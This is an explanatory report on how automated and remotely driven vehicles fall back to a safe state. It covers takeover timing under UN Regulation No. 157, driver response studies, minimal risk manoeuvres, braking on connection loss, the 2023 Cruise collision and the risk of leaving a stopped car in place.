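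ISO sorts the limits of driving automation by how much warning they allow. A motorway exit is a long-term limit, which the car can announce well in advance. A construction site that the system cannot handle is a mid-term limit, which gives the driver some time to take over. A short-term limit, such as one caused by sensor range, requires the driver to take over immediately. A driver who is reading cannot do that, so ISO associates short-term limits with systems whose driver watches the road.

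### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The regulation applies the timing condition most strictly to planned events, such as reaching the exit where the permitted road ends. The car must issue its takeover request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a constant 100 km/h, with the shortest permitted wait and braking at 4 m/s², the request must come at least 374 m before the exit. For failures and unplanned events, such as roadworks or a load falling off a truck, the car must issue the request on detection, and the regulation cannot guarantee any particular distance.

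It also sets times for monitoring the driver and for acting when the driver does not respond.

| What happens | What the car must or may do |
|---|---|
| The driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt | Issue a takeover request |
| Fewer than two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available | Warn the driver at once, and issue a takeover request if the warning has continued for 15 seconds |
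| A takeover request has begun | Escalate it within 4 seconds and, if the car is moving, add a vibration or similar physical warning |
| The driver does not take over | Start the minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began |
| The car or its automation fails severely | It may start the manoeuvre immediately |

These times can add up to a long delay. If a driver loses consciousness just after the car has confirmed that he is available, 30 seconds may pass before the car warns him, another 15 before it issues a takeover request, and at least 10 more before it starts the manoeuvre. In those 55 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 1.5 km. The delay is tolerable if the automation is working normally, since the car is still driving itself, but risky if the car needs the driver's help during that time.

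The ten-second minimum applies even when the car has good evidence that nobody will respond. If the driver has climbed into the back seat, the car must still issue a request and wait, and it may not stop during that time unless the situation requires it. The fixed minimum gives slow drivers a chance to take over, but it would make sense to allow a shorter wait when the driver's seat is empty.

Severe failures are the only exception to the ten-second wait. They include a loss of power supply, a failure of the braking system and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. In a severe failure, the car may brake harder than 4 m/s². The regulation permits an immediate manoeuvre but does not require one, and the manufacturer declares which failures will trigger it. That seems reasonable, because a driver who is already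 reaching for the wheel may handle a burst tyre better than a damaged automation system would. But two cars with the same failure may respond differently as a result.

These times come from the text that took effect in January 2023 and appear to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements on matters such as lane changes, electrical interference and the system's status after a restart. None of the summaries mentions takeover or monitoring times. The fourth supplement took effect on 11 January 2026, according to the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025).

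The UN rules of June 2026 include Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in general (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A proposed fifth supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they are approved under No. 185.

### How quickly people take over

Most evidence about takeovers comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. It found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles.

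*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses the data, explains that each of the 519 values in this range is the mean for one test condition, not the time of one driver. In the slowest condition, the drivers took almost 20 seconds on average, so at least one of them took at least that long. Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about their own meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

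On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request used sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers can take control much more slowly when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a secondary task. Take-over requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway conditions. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and their times were longer and more variable with a secondary task. The UN regulation's ten-second wait could have run out before the slowest drivers took over, although its escalating warnings would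 probably have sped them up.

Takeover times measured in real cars have been shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with an overall mean of 1.14 seconds and manufacturer means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers and situations may also have differed, so the shorter times don't show that simulators exaggerate how long people take.

Experiments may also make people look faster than they would be in everyday use. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory task while travelling at 100 km/h and received a takeover request 7 seconds before reaching a collision site. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, and the researchers had told them to respond at once. These participants were awake and expected a request within a minute, unlike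 a driver who has been watching films for an hour. The data also exclude unconscious drivers, who would not respond at all.

### Control after the takeover

Takeover time measures only how long the driver takes to start controlling the vehicle. In the review by Liang and colleagues, it ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. After that input, the driver may still have to understand the traffic, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

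Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time to take over respond quickly but tend to overreact. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that a faster takeover is not necessarily safer. It recommends also looking at how hard the driver brakes, how much distance remains to the vehicle ahead, and the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course or speed. A long time to collision with the car ahead does not by itself show that a takeover was safe, because the driver may have kept it long by braking abruptly and endangering the car behind.

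*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews evidence that drivers who understand the traffic better do not always control the car better. In one study, drivers' awareness of the situation before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or on how well they steered, whereas mental stress made both worse. The paper argues that mental load and spare mental capacity matter more than awareness alone. A camera that confirms a driver is looking at the road therefore provides only weak evidence that the driver will control the car well.

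Liang and colleagues divide the time available before the hazard into the takeover time and a buffer for the driver to act. Across studies that recommended a particular total, they calculated averages of 2.65 seconds for the takeover time and 6.00 seconds for the buffer. On these figures, drivers need more than twice as long after their first input as before it. The total of 8.65 seconds is less than the UN regulation's ten seconds, but it is based on averages, so it is a poor guide to how long slow drivers need.

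### Why the average makes a poor deadline

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a few taking much longer. In a selection of results that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the slowest group was older drivers who were reading. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, about 42% of them would miss a deadline set at the average, and about 1.2% would need more than ten seconds.

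The average takeover time also depends on the deadline. In a study by Shahini and colleagues, included in the same review, drivers given 5, 8 and 10 seconds took 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds on average. Drivers seem to use some of the extra time, so an engineer can't assume that takeover times measured under one deadline will stay the same under another.

A deadline should instead come from the slow end of the distribution, for the drivers and conditions that the system will encounter. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) makes a similar recommendation based on Eriksson and Stanton's results. But the timing condition determines how long the car can wait, and if that is less time than people need, the design should not depend on the person at all.

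### Starting too early or too late

An early fallback leaves more room for the manoeuvre, but it interrupts people who were about to respond. The following figures use the distribution for older drivers who were reading, and an invented rate of 1 driver in 1,000 being asleep or unconscious. In 10,000 takeover requests, 10 drivers would never respond and the rest eventually would.

| Length of wait | Drivers interrupted although they would have responded | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
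|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 2,900 | 139 m |
| 10 seconds | About 120 | 278 m |
| 15 seconds | About 6 | 417 m |

After ten seconds, about 92% of the drivers who have not yet responded would still do so. Most manoeuvres started then would therefore prove unnecessary, although the car cannot identify which ones in advance. Waiting five more seconds would prevent nearly all of these, but the car would travel another 139 m. The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on the tail of an assumed distribution of response times.

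Needless manoeuvres carry their own risk. A car that brakes in a motorway lane, for example after losing its link to a remote driver, may be hit from behind. Waiting longer before treating a brief gap in the signal as a lost link reduces this risk, but a remotely driven car may have nobody in control during the wait. Aircraft need different lost-link procedures because they cannot stop.

Requesting a takeover too early can also be dangerous. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. They conclude that takeovers improve as the time available rises above what the driver needs but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long, though they do not give a figure for when this happens. Older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another study found 10 seconds acceptable. Experience can probably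 help or hurt later takeovers, since a clearly needed takeover may prepare the driver for the next one, while repeated pointless requests may teach the driver to ignore them.

The car can avoid part of this dilemma by slowing down while it waits. If the car in the worked example slows at a gentle 1 m/s² during the ten seconds, it reaches 64 km/h and then needs only another 40 m to stop. It travels 267 m in total instead of 374 m, and the driver still has the full ten seconds. Slowing down in fast traffic carries some risk, but following drivers can handle it more easily than a sudden stop. When there is too little time even for this, as after some severe failures, the car has to start the manoeuvre immediately, even though it may be unnecessary.

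### Who is in control during the fallback

If the manoeuvre starts after ten seconds, almost all of the 120 slow drivers in the example would respond within the next seven seconds, while the car is still braking. The fallback would then routinely involve conflicts of authority between the driver and the car.

The UN regulation usually gives priority to the driver. During a takeover request or a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driver can switch the system off by steering with enough force for long enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also switches it off if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver who brakes without holding the wheel can slow the car but does not switch off the automatic steering, so the car is never left unsteered.

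As an exception, the car may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it creates an imminent risk of collision. The car may also delay handing over control during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk has passed. A collision counts as imminent only when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent it. The car could therefore block a driver who steers into a vehicle alongside, but not necessarily one who takes over in thick fog and accelerates back to 130 km/h.

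*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports four studies of the transition phase, including a video survey and an experiment on whether allowing or blocking driver interventions reduces the risk of collision. Drivers intervened mainly because they preferred different manoeuvres from the ones automated vehicles perform. For example, a driver who sees the car braking in a live lane may well try to steer for the hard shoulder. Karakaya found that supporting the driver's decision with information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes can reduce the risk in some circumstances.

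The opposite policy is to refuse the driver's input altogether. SAE International allows level 4 systems, which must be able to complete the fallback alone, to do this if it reduces the risk of a crash. The case for refusing input is strongest in the last seconds of a manoeuvre, when a person who has just woken up has no time to understand the situation. The drawback is that people notice things the car was not designed to detect, such as smoke in the cabin or a police officer waving the car on.

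A rule that always favours the driver or always favours the car therefore seems worse than one that depends on what has failed. If the car has a clear view of the next lane and the driver steers towards another vehicle, the car should block the input. If the sensors on that side have failed, the car has no good basis for blocking it. The regulation partly allows this. Manufacturers may use different rules for overriding the system after a severe failure if they declare them and a technical service assesses how well they work.

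A remote operator's correct command can become dangerous if it arrives late. Suppose an operator allows a shuttle to pass a parked van, but the link drops for 20 seconds and the permission arrives after the shuttle has begun its fallback. By then a cyclist may be alongside. Designers can give every command an expiry time and require fresh permission before the shuttle moves again.

Stop commands should also go through such checks, even though an emergency stop button on a factory machine works for anybody who presses it. For example, a shuttle that receives a stop command while crossing a railway line should clear the tracks before it stops.

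## Stopping a road vehicle as the fallback

The shuttle needs little more than brakes to stop on the spot, but to clear the tracks first it also needs working steering, enough power and some way to determine where the crossing ends. The same trade-off applies to road vehicles in general, because manoeuvres that end in a better place need more of the vehicle to be working, often just after part of it has failed.

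### Four ways to stop

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), divides minimal risk manoeuvres into traffic lane stops and road shoulder stops. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes without following the lane, and in an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. A car can also drive on to a chosen place, such as a car park or depot, which is more demanding than any of these stops. The four options need roughly the following.

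| Option | Sensing | Steering | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | None in principle, though a view ahead lets the car brake harder for an obstacle | Enough to keep the wheels straight | Brakes, for a few seconds |
| In-lane stop | The car's position in the lane and the road ahead | Small corrections until standstill | Brakes, steering, sensors and computer, for a few seconds |
| Shoulder stop | Also the neighbouring lanes, traffic approaching from behind, and whether the shoulder is wide enough and empty | One or more lane changes | The same equipment for perhaps half a minute, and usually the motor |
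| Driving on to a chosen place | Nearly everything that normal driving needs, plus a way to find the place | Full steering, including turns | Everything, for minutes |

A straight stop suits only fairly straight roads. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that starts in the middle of its lane and brakes from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² without steering stops about 4.7 m from the lane's centre. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the lane is 3.5 m wide, it crosses the line after about 41 m, less than half of its stopping distance. Even on a straight road, a heading error of one degree would move it 1.7 m sideways before it stopped.

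An in-lane stop avoids this drift if the steering still has power and the car has data on where the lane goes. A car that has just lost its cameras might still follow a stored path for a few seconds, but it would not detect anything that had since moved into that path.

Reaching the shoulder becomes harder as the car slows down. Suppose traffic in the next lane is travelling at 100 km/h, and the nearest driver there takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². A car that changes lanes at 80 km/h needs a gap of at least 11 m behind it, whereas one that has slowed to 40 km/h needs at least 63 m and rear sensors with at least that range. A car heading for the shoulder may therefore have to keep its speed up at first, which lengthens its stopping distance if it has to stop in its lane instead.

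A car may have to change its plan for stopping if a lorry is already parked on the shoulder or a side sensor fails halfway through the manoeuvre. Such changes are common enough that ISO includes a change of manoeuvre type in its classification.

ISO 23793-1 sets minimum requirements and test procedures only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, and only for light-duty vehicles with level 3 to 5 automation. It covers the whole manoeuvre but not the decision to begin it, because the industry has not generally agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore pass the in-lane stop tests and still begin the stop too late.

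*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that the most basic stop, in which a vehicle does not analyse its surroundings, is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, because minimising risk requires the vehicle to consider its environment and estimate the risk. On this view, a car that simply brakes whenever its radio link fails may well reach a minimal risk condition, but only by luck.

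### Braking when the connection fails

A remotely driven car may have no automation that can drive it, so when the link fails, it can do little except brake blindly. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) report that current concepts for remote driving on public roads often use immediate braking to a standstill as the fallback. They simulated how often the vehicle behind would then run into the car.

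They used recordings of real traffic from the uniD dataset, taken on a stretch of city road with a 50 km/h limit. They selected every frame in which a car or van had clearly been following another vehicle for at least a second. This gave about 186,000 start scenes, each with the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. In every scene, the front vehicle loses its link and brakes at once, and the simulation checks whether the follower hits it.

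The follower obeys one of two models. In the sudden braking model, the driver carries on at the same speed for a fixed reaction time and then brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s², which Brettin and colleagues chose as a compromise between normal and emergency braking. The intelligent driver model, a standard model of traffic flow, instead adjusts the follower's acceleration continuously:

acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²], where *g* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*))

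Here *v* is the follower's speed, *v*₀ the driver's desired speed (50 km/h), *s* the actual gap, *g* the desired gap and Δ*v* the speed at which the follower is closing the gap. The other values are a minimum gap *s*₀ of 2 m, a time headway *T* of 1.6 seconds, a maximum acceleration *a* of 0.73 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate *b* of 1.67 m/s². When both vehicles travel at a steady 50 km/h, the desired gap is about 24 m. If the actual gap falls below the desired one, the last term grows and the driver brakes harder, up to the same limit of 3.41 m/s². Brettin and colleagues added a reaction time to this model too.

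These are the shares of start scenes that ended in a collision:

| Follower's reaction time | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², sudden braking model | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², intelligent driver model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², sudden braking model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 s | 0.92% | 0.92% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
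| 1.0 s | 8.06% | 8.74% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| 1.5 s | 27.44% | 46.65% | 6.24% | 7.19% |
| 2.0 s | 49.04% | 73.09% | 19.12% | 34.96% |
| 2.5 s | 65.13% | 86.09% | 37.44% | 82.63% |

The results depend heavily on reaction time. Brettin and colleagues cite a source that uses 2 seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers and an American road-design guide that uses 2.5 seconds. Values like these are meant to cover slow drivers too, so the bottom rows probably overstate how often a typical follower would crash. The models also diverge at long reaction times, because the intelligent driver model brakes gradually while the sudden braking model applies full braking at once.

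Stronger brakes do not solve the problem if both vehicles have them. When Brettin and colleagues let both vehicles brake at up to 6.5 m/s², using the intelligent driver model and a one-second reaction time, the collision rate was 10.25%, slightly higher than at 3.41 m/s². The reason is simplest in the sudden braking model. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, they need the same braking distance, so the gap between them shrinks by the distance the follower covers while reacting. At 50 km/h with a one-second reaction time, that is 13.9 m, whatever the braking rate.

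The sample of 186,000 scenes has limited variety, because consecutive frames of the same two vehicles count as separate scenes and all the scenes come from one stretch of road. A single pair of vehicles produced all 63 of the collisions at zero reaction time with the harder braking. The simulated following vehicles cannot swerve, and they lack the automatic emergency braking that could prevent or soften many of these collisions in newer cars.

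The percentages also don't estimate how often such crashes would happen on real roads. Brettin and colleagues call the simulation a plausibility check and point out that the frequency depends on how reliable the connection is. If a fleet lost its link 1,000 times a year while moving, and another vehicle was following in a fifth of these cases, a collision rate of 8.74% would result in about 17 collisions a year. If the fleet lost its link only ten times a year, it would have about one collision every six years.

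Brettin and colleagues give an upper limit of 50 km/h for impact speeds but did not calculate them. They rate severity using SAE guidance, which assigns at least the lowest injury class to rear impacts above a threshold somewhere between 4 and 10 km/h. A heavy truck behind the car would make serious injury more likely. Sending the car out empty removes its passengers from danger, but the truck driver could still be hurt, the impact could push the car onto the pavement, or a third vehicle could hit the truck.

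They conclude that braking this hard on connection loss is not a proper fallback in the situations they analysed. That seems right for a car that often has traffic close behind it. But a better fallback would have to steer the car and monitor the road, so the car would need a system able to drive it without human supervision. Much of the appeal of remote driving is that it seems to avoid the need for such a system.

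### Hard or gentle braking

The table suggests that gentler braking helps, and a hand calculation for one case shows how much it helps and what the drawback is. Two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), 10 m apart. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s², and the one behind does the same one second later.

1. The first car stops after 13.9²/(2 × 8), or about 12.1 m.
2. The follower therefore has 10 + 12.1 = 22.1 m before it reaches the stopped car.
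3. It uses up 13.9 m during the one-second reaction, which leaves 8.2 m for braking. It would need 12.1 m.
4. Its speed on impact is √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 8.2), or about 7.9 m/s, which is 28 km/h.

If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it is still moving at 10.9 m/s when the follower starts to brake, and the gap has shrunk only to 8.5 m. The follower then brakes much harder than the car in front, so the gap never falls below about 7.6 m.

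Repeating the calculation with a middle braking rate and a slower follower gives this comparison, with the follower always braking at 8 m/s²:

| First car brakes at | Its stopping distance | Follower reacts after 1 s | Follower reacts after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 12 m | Collision at 28 km/h | Collision at a closing speed of about 46 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 16 m | Stops about 0.1 m short | Collision at a closing speed of about 39 km/h |
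| 3 m/s² | 32 m | At least 7.6 m apart | At least 0.4 m apart |

The second column shows the drawback of gentle braking. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² travels 20 m further than one that brakes at 8 m/s². If a queue of traffic is standing 20 m ahead when the link fails, the gently braking car hits it at about 31 km/h, slightly faster than the 28 km/h rear-end collision it avoided. Hitting a pedestrian 20 m ahead would be far worse than that rear-end collision, because the people in the following car are protected by a crumple zone and seat belts. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that their study counts only rear-end collisions, which makes very gentle braking look safer than it is.

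A car without steering also drifts farther if it brakes gently. On a city bend with a radius of 200 m, a car that keeps its wheels straight ends up about 0.4 m off its line if it brakes at 8 m/s². If it brakes at 3 m/s², it ends up about 2.6 m off, which could put it in the oncoming lane.

A car that can see ahead can avoid much of this by braking gently by default and harder when something is in the way. A car that cannot see ahead has to use a rate chosen in advance, and no fixed rate is right for both a clear road with a van close behind and a road with a child in front and nothing behind. At 6 m/s², the middle row, the car avoids a collision with the one-second follower and needs only 4 m more to stop, but a slightly slower reaction or a shorter gap would bring the collision back.

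Speed matters at least as much as the braking rate. At 15 km/h, a following driver who reacts in one second and brakes as hard as the car in front needs a gap of only about 4 m. The car in front can stop within 3 m at a gentle 3 m/s², so the choice between hard and gentle braking hardly matters for a slow city shuttle.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A car that can sense its surroundings can still select an unsafe maneuver. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi ran over her and stopped, then started to pull over with her pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

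Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause of the crash. Koopman (2024) used both reports for his own analysis, though the Exponent report is public only in redacted form.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the human-driven car before the two collided. After she landed in front of the robotaxi, its software classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane. The right response was an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the same investigation found the car failed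 to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had struck her, and was wrong about its own position.

In a recall filed on 7 November 2023, Cruise told the safety regulator NHTSA that its collision detection software could make a car try to pull out of traffic "instead of remaining stationary". This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. The recall covered the software on 950 vehicles.

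Both accounts come from Cruise or from firms it paid, so neither independently confirms the other. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel represents GM as well as Cruise, and that its report contains almost nothing about Cruise's interactions with GM, its parent company. That is a good reason to be cautious about who knew what, but it casts less doubt on the technical finding, because a company has little reason to invent a defect that makes its own software responsible for an injury.

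Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor side collision. It gets the car out of traffic, protects its passengers from a second impact and leaves room for an ambulance. Smith's test of where a car should stop, the expected minimal risk condition, would also normally favour the edge of the road. The manoeuvre caused further injury because the car was responding to a side collision that had not happened.

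A system can reliably rank possible manoeuvres only if it has accurate information about its situation, which is especially doubtful just after a crash. The impact may damage sensors or knock them out of alignment, and the car may be unable to detect a person lying against its bumper even if it tracked them easily while they were standing. The car's good tracking before the impact was therefore poor evidence that its picture of the scene was still accurate a second later.

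A rough calculation shows how sure the car needed to be that nobody was underneath before it pulled over. Suppose that after a minor collision, staying in the lane causes 1 unit of expected harm and pulling over causes 0.2, or 1,000 if somebody is under the car. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is there is below about 0.08%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would lead to a similar conclusion, because the benefit of moving is small and the possible harm is very large. A car that has just hit something and can no longer find a person it was tracking a moment ago does not have nearly enough evidence to put the chance that low.

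One remedy would be a rule that the car may not move after a collision until it has accounted for everyone it was tracking nearby. This would leave more robotaxis standing in the street after harmless scrapes, which San Francisco's emergency services were already complaining about. Given the greater harm of moving a car with someone underneath, the extra stops seem justified, at least until a person has looked under the car.

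Early reports of the crash also left out what the car did after it first stopped, which mattered most for judging the fallback. According to Fortune, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. That stop was the correct response, so this account made the fallback appear to have worked. Cruise says that the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had failed to disclose in a meeting that the car had moved forward after stopping and dragged her.

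### The case for a simple stop

After a collision like this one, stopping and staying in place is an attractive fallback because it is simple and does not require the car to identify what it hit. Staying in place is essential, since the Cruise car did stop before it moved off again.

A simple stop also depends on few functions. Suppose each function a manoeuvre needs has an independent 99% chance of working after a fault. A straight stop that needs two functions would then succeed about 98% of the time, and a shoulder stop that needs eight about 92%. Real functions often share a power supply or a computer and may fail together, so the true difference could be larger or smaller, but the more complicated manoeuvre will rarely be the more reliable one.

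The strongest argument for a straight stop may be that it is easier to verify than a stop on the shoulder. To test a straight stop, an engineer might combine five speeds, four road surfaces and three vehicle loads, which makes 60 tests, few enough to run on a track. A shoulder stop adds factors such as the speed and distance of the nearest car in the next lane, the width of the shoulder and whatever is parked on it. Five extra factors with four values each would raise the number of combinations to more than 61,000. The engineer could simulate most of these, but would have to show that the simulation is accurate. Other drivers also find a braking car easier to understand than one that crosses two lanes with a damaged sensor.

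The main objection is that a simple stop is easy to verify only as a manoeuvre, and much of the risk comes from the surroundings. In the connection-loss simulation, the car always carries out its stop perfectly, but the vehicle behind often hits it anyway. The danger from traffic behind also continues for as long as the car stands there. A simple stop is therefore most convincing for slow vehicles on streets where others can easily see them and go around, and least convincing in a fast motorway lane.

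Many cars will need both kinds of fallback. A sensible arrangement keeps a simple stop available on separate equipment and allows a more ambitious manoeuvre only while the car has positive evidence that the way is clear. The car therefore stops when in doubt, which suits the Cruise case. This may be too cautious on a motorway, where a car that stops because of slight doubt about the shoulder exposes itself to a known danger to avoid a possible one.

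### How the UN regulation treats these manoeuvres

A UN forum voted in June 2026 for UN Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems, but the regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries in the underlying treaty have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

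The regulation calls the end state a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the regulation's annexes. The newer term seems more accurate, since it is usually possible to show that a car has reduced a risk but not that it has reached the lowest risk possible.

According to AUTOCRYPT, a system that asks a person to take over and gets no answer must bring the vehicle to this condition by itself. The choice of manoeuvre is largely open. According to a proposed guidance text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements cover when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposed text, the vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with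 hazard lights. Examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

The drafters did not fully agree on how demanding this fallback should be. In a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE objected to a passage suggesting that systems without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. SAE's version would have every system that leaves its operational design domain aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Four days later, another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs recommended leaving out an explanation of how fallbacks differ between systems with and without a fallback user. The working group had not fully explored the question, so the proposal left it to the next phase of work.

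This openness fits the regulation's general approach. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Regulation No. 157, with its ten-second wait and its normal braking limit of 4 m/s², is much more prescriptive. The looser approach has an advantage here, because a fixed duty to leave the traffic lane would have required the Cruise car to make the mistake it did. But the quality of the fallback then depends heavily on how critically somebody reads the safety case.

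Monitoring may not catch a poor choice either. SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft did not require a report if a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition but conflicts occurred in the process. If a car braked to a stop and was nearly hit from behind, the incident might not appear in regulators' figures.

Purely remote driving appears to fall outside the regulation. The parallel global rules, as quoted by AUTOCRYPT, define an automated driving system as hardware and software that can continuously perform the entire driving task. A remotely driven car that can only brake when its link fails does not meet that definition, so whether its fallback is acceptable would depend on other rules.

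## How long a fallback state stays safe and how a system leaves it

The danger from a stopped car depends largely on how long it stands there. If it blocks a city lane with its hazard lights on, perhaps a few dozen drivers have to steer around it in two minutes, but over two hours it may be thousands, and any one of them could hit it while looking at a phone. Night may also fall, or a passenger may get tired of waiting and walk out into the traffic.

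The risk of a single fallback can be written as

risk per fallback = *m* + *ht*

where *m* is the risk of the manoeuvre, *h* is the hourly risk of the position and *t* is the number of hours the car stays there. Suppose that stopping in lane has a manoeuvre risk of 0.00001 (a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious collision) and a standing risk of 0.0001 per hour. Reaching the shoulder is harder but standing there is safer, so the figures are 0.00004 and 0.00001. All of these numbers are invented.

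| Time until the car leaves | Risk if it stops in lane | Risk if it stops on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.000013 | 0.000040 |
| 20 minutes | 0.000043 | 0.000043 |
| 2 hours | 0.000210 | 0.000060 |

The two options carry equal risk when the wait for help is 20 minutes, because reaching the shoulder adds 0.00003 to the risk and waiting there reduces it by 0.00009 per hour. The better place to stop therefore depends on how quickly help comes, and the car usually lacks that information when it has to choose.

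Designers can use the average recovery time instead, since the risk grows in proportion to *t*, but they can't use the typical time. If nine stops in ten last 2 minutes and the tenth lasts 4 hours, the average is about 26 minutes and stopping on the shoulder is the better policy, even though stopping in lane would have been safer nine times out of ten.

The formula also assumes that the hourly risk stays constant, which may not be true. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that several Waymo robotaxis had to be towed in San Francisco after the Fourth of July celebrations. The company said their batteries had died in heavy traffic. A car waiting for help also uses power for its computers and sensors. Once the battery is empty, a remote operator can no longer help, and the car must wait until a tow truck reaches it.

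### Frequency, position and recovery

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, proposed a criterion that includes recovery. As Kröger and Brettin summarise it, whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable depends on how often the car performs the manoeuvre, how risky the position is and how fast somebody resolves the stop. A simple way to combine the three is

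yearly risk = *f*(*m* + *h*/*r*)

where *f* is the number of fallbacks a year and *r* is the resolving rate. A rate of 3 per hour means that the average stop lasts 20 minutes.

The result needs a limit to compare it with. Some of the same researchers had already suggested a form for one. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, so that serious injuries, for example, have a stricter limit than dented bumpers. Suppose a fleet's fallbacks may cause at most 0.05 serious collisions a year, or one every 20 years. With the invented risks above, the average stop may last this long:

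| Fallbacks a year | In lane | On the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 24 minutes | 1 hour |
| 2,000 | 9 minutes | Not acceptable for any duration |

In the bottom row, the lane changes needed to reach the shoulder exceed the limit on their own, without counting any time stopped there. So the same stop on the same road can be acceptable for one fleet but not for another. An operator who exceeds the limit can make fallbacks rarer, choose better places to stop or hire more recovery crews.

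Gyllenhammar and colleagues also argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, which Kröger and Brettin describe as ordered by how restrictive they are. A car with one dirty side camera might only need to pull into the next car park, while a car losing power has to stop at once.

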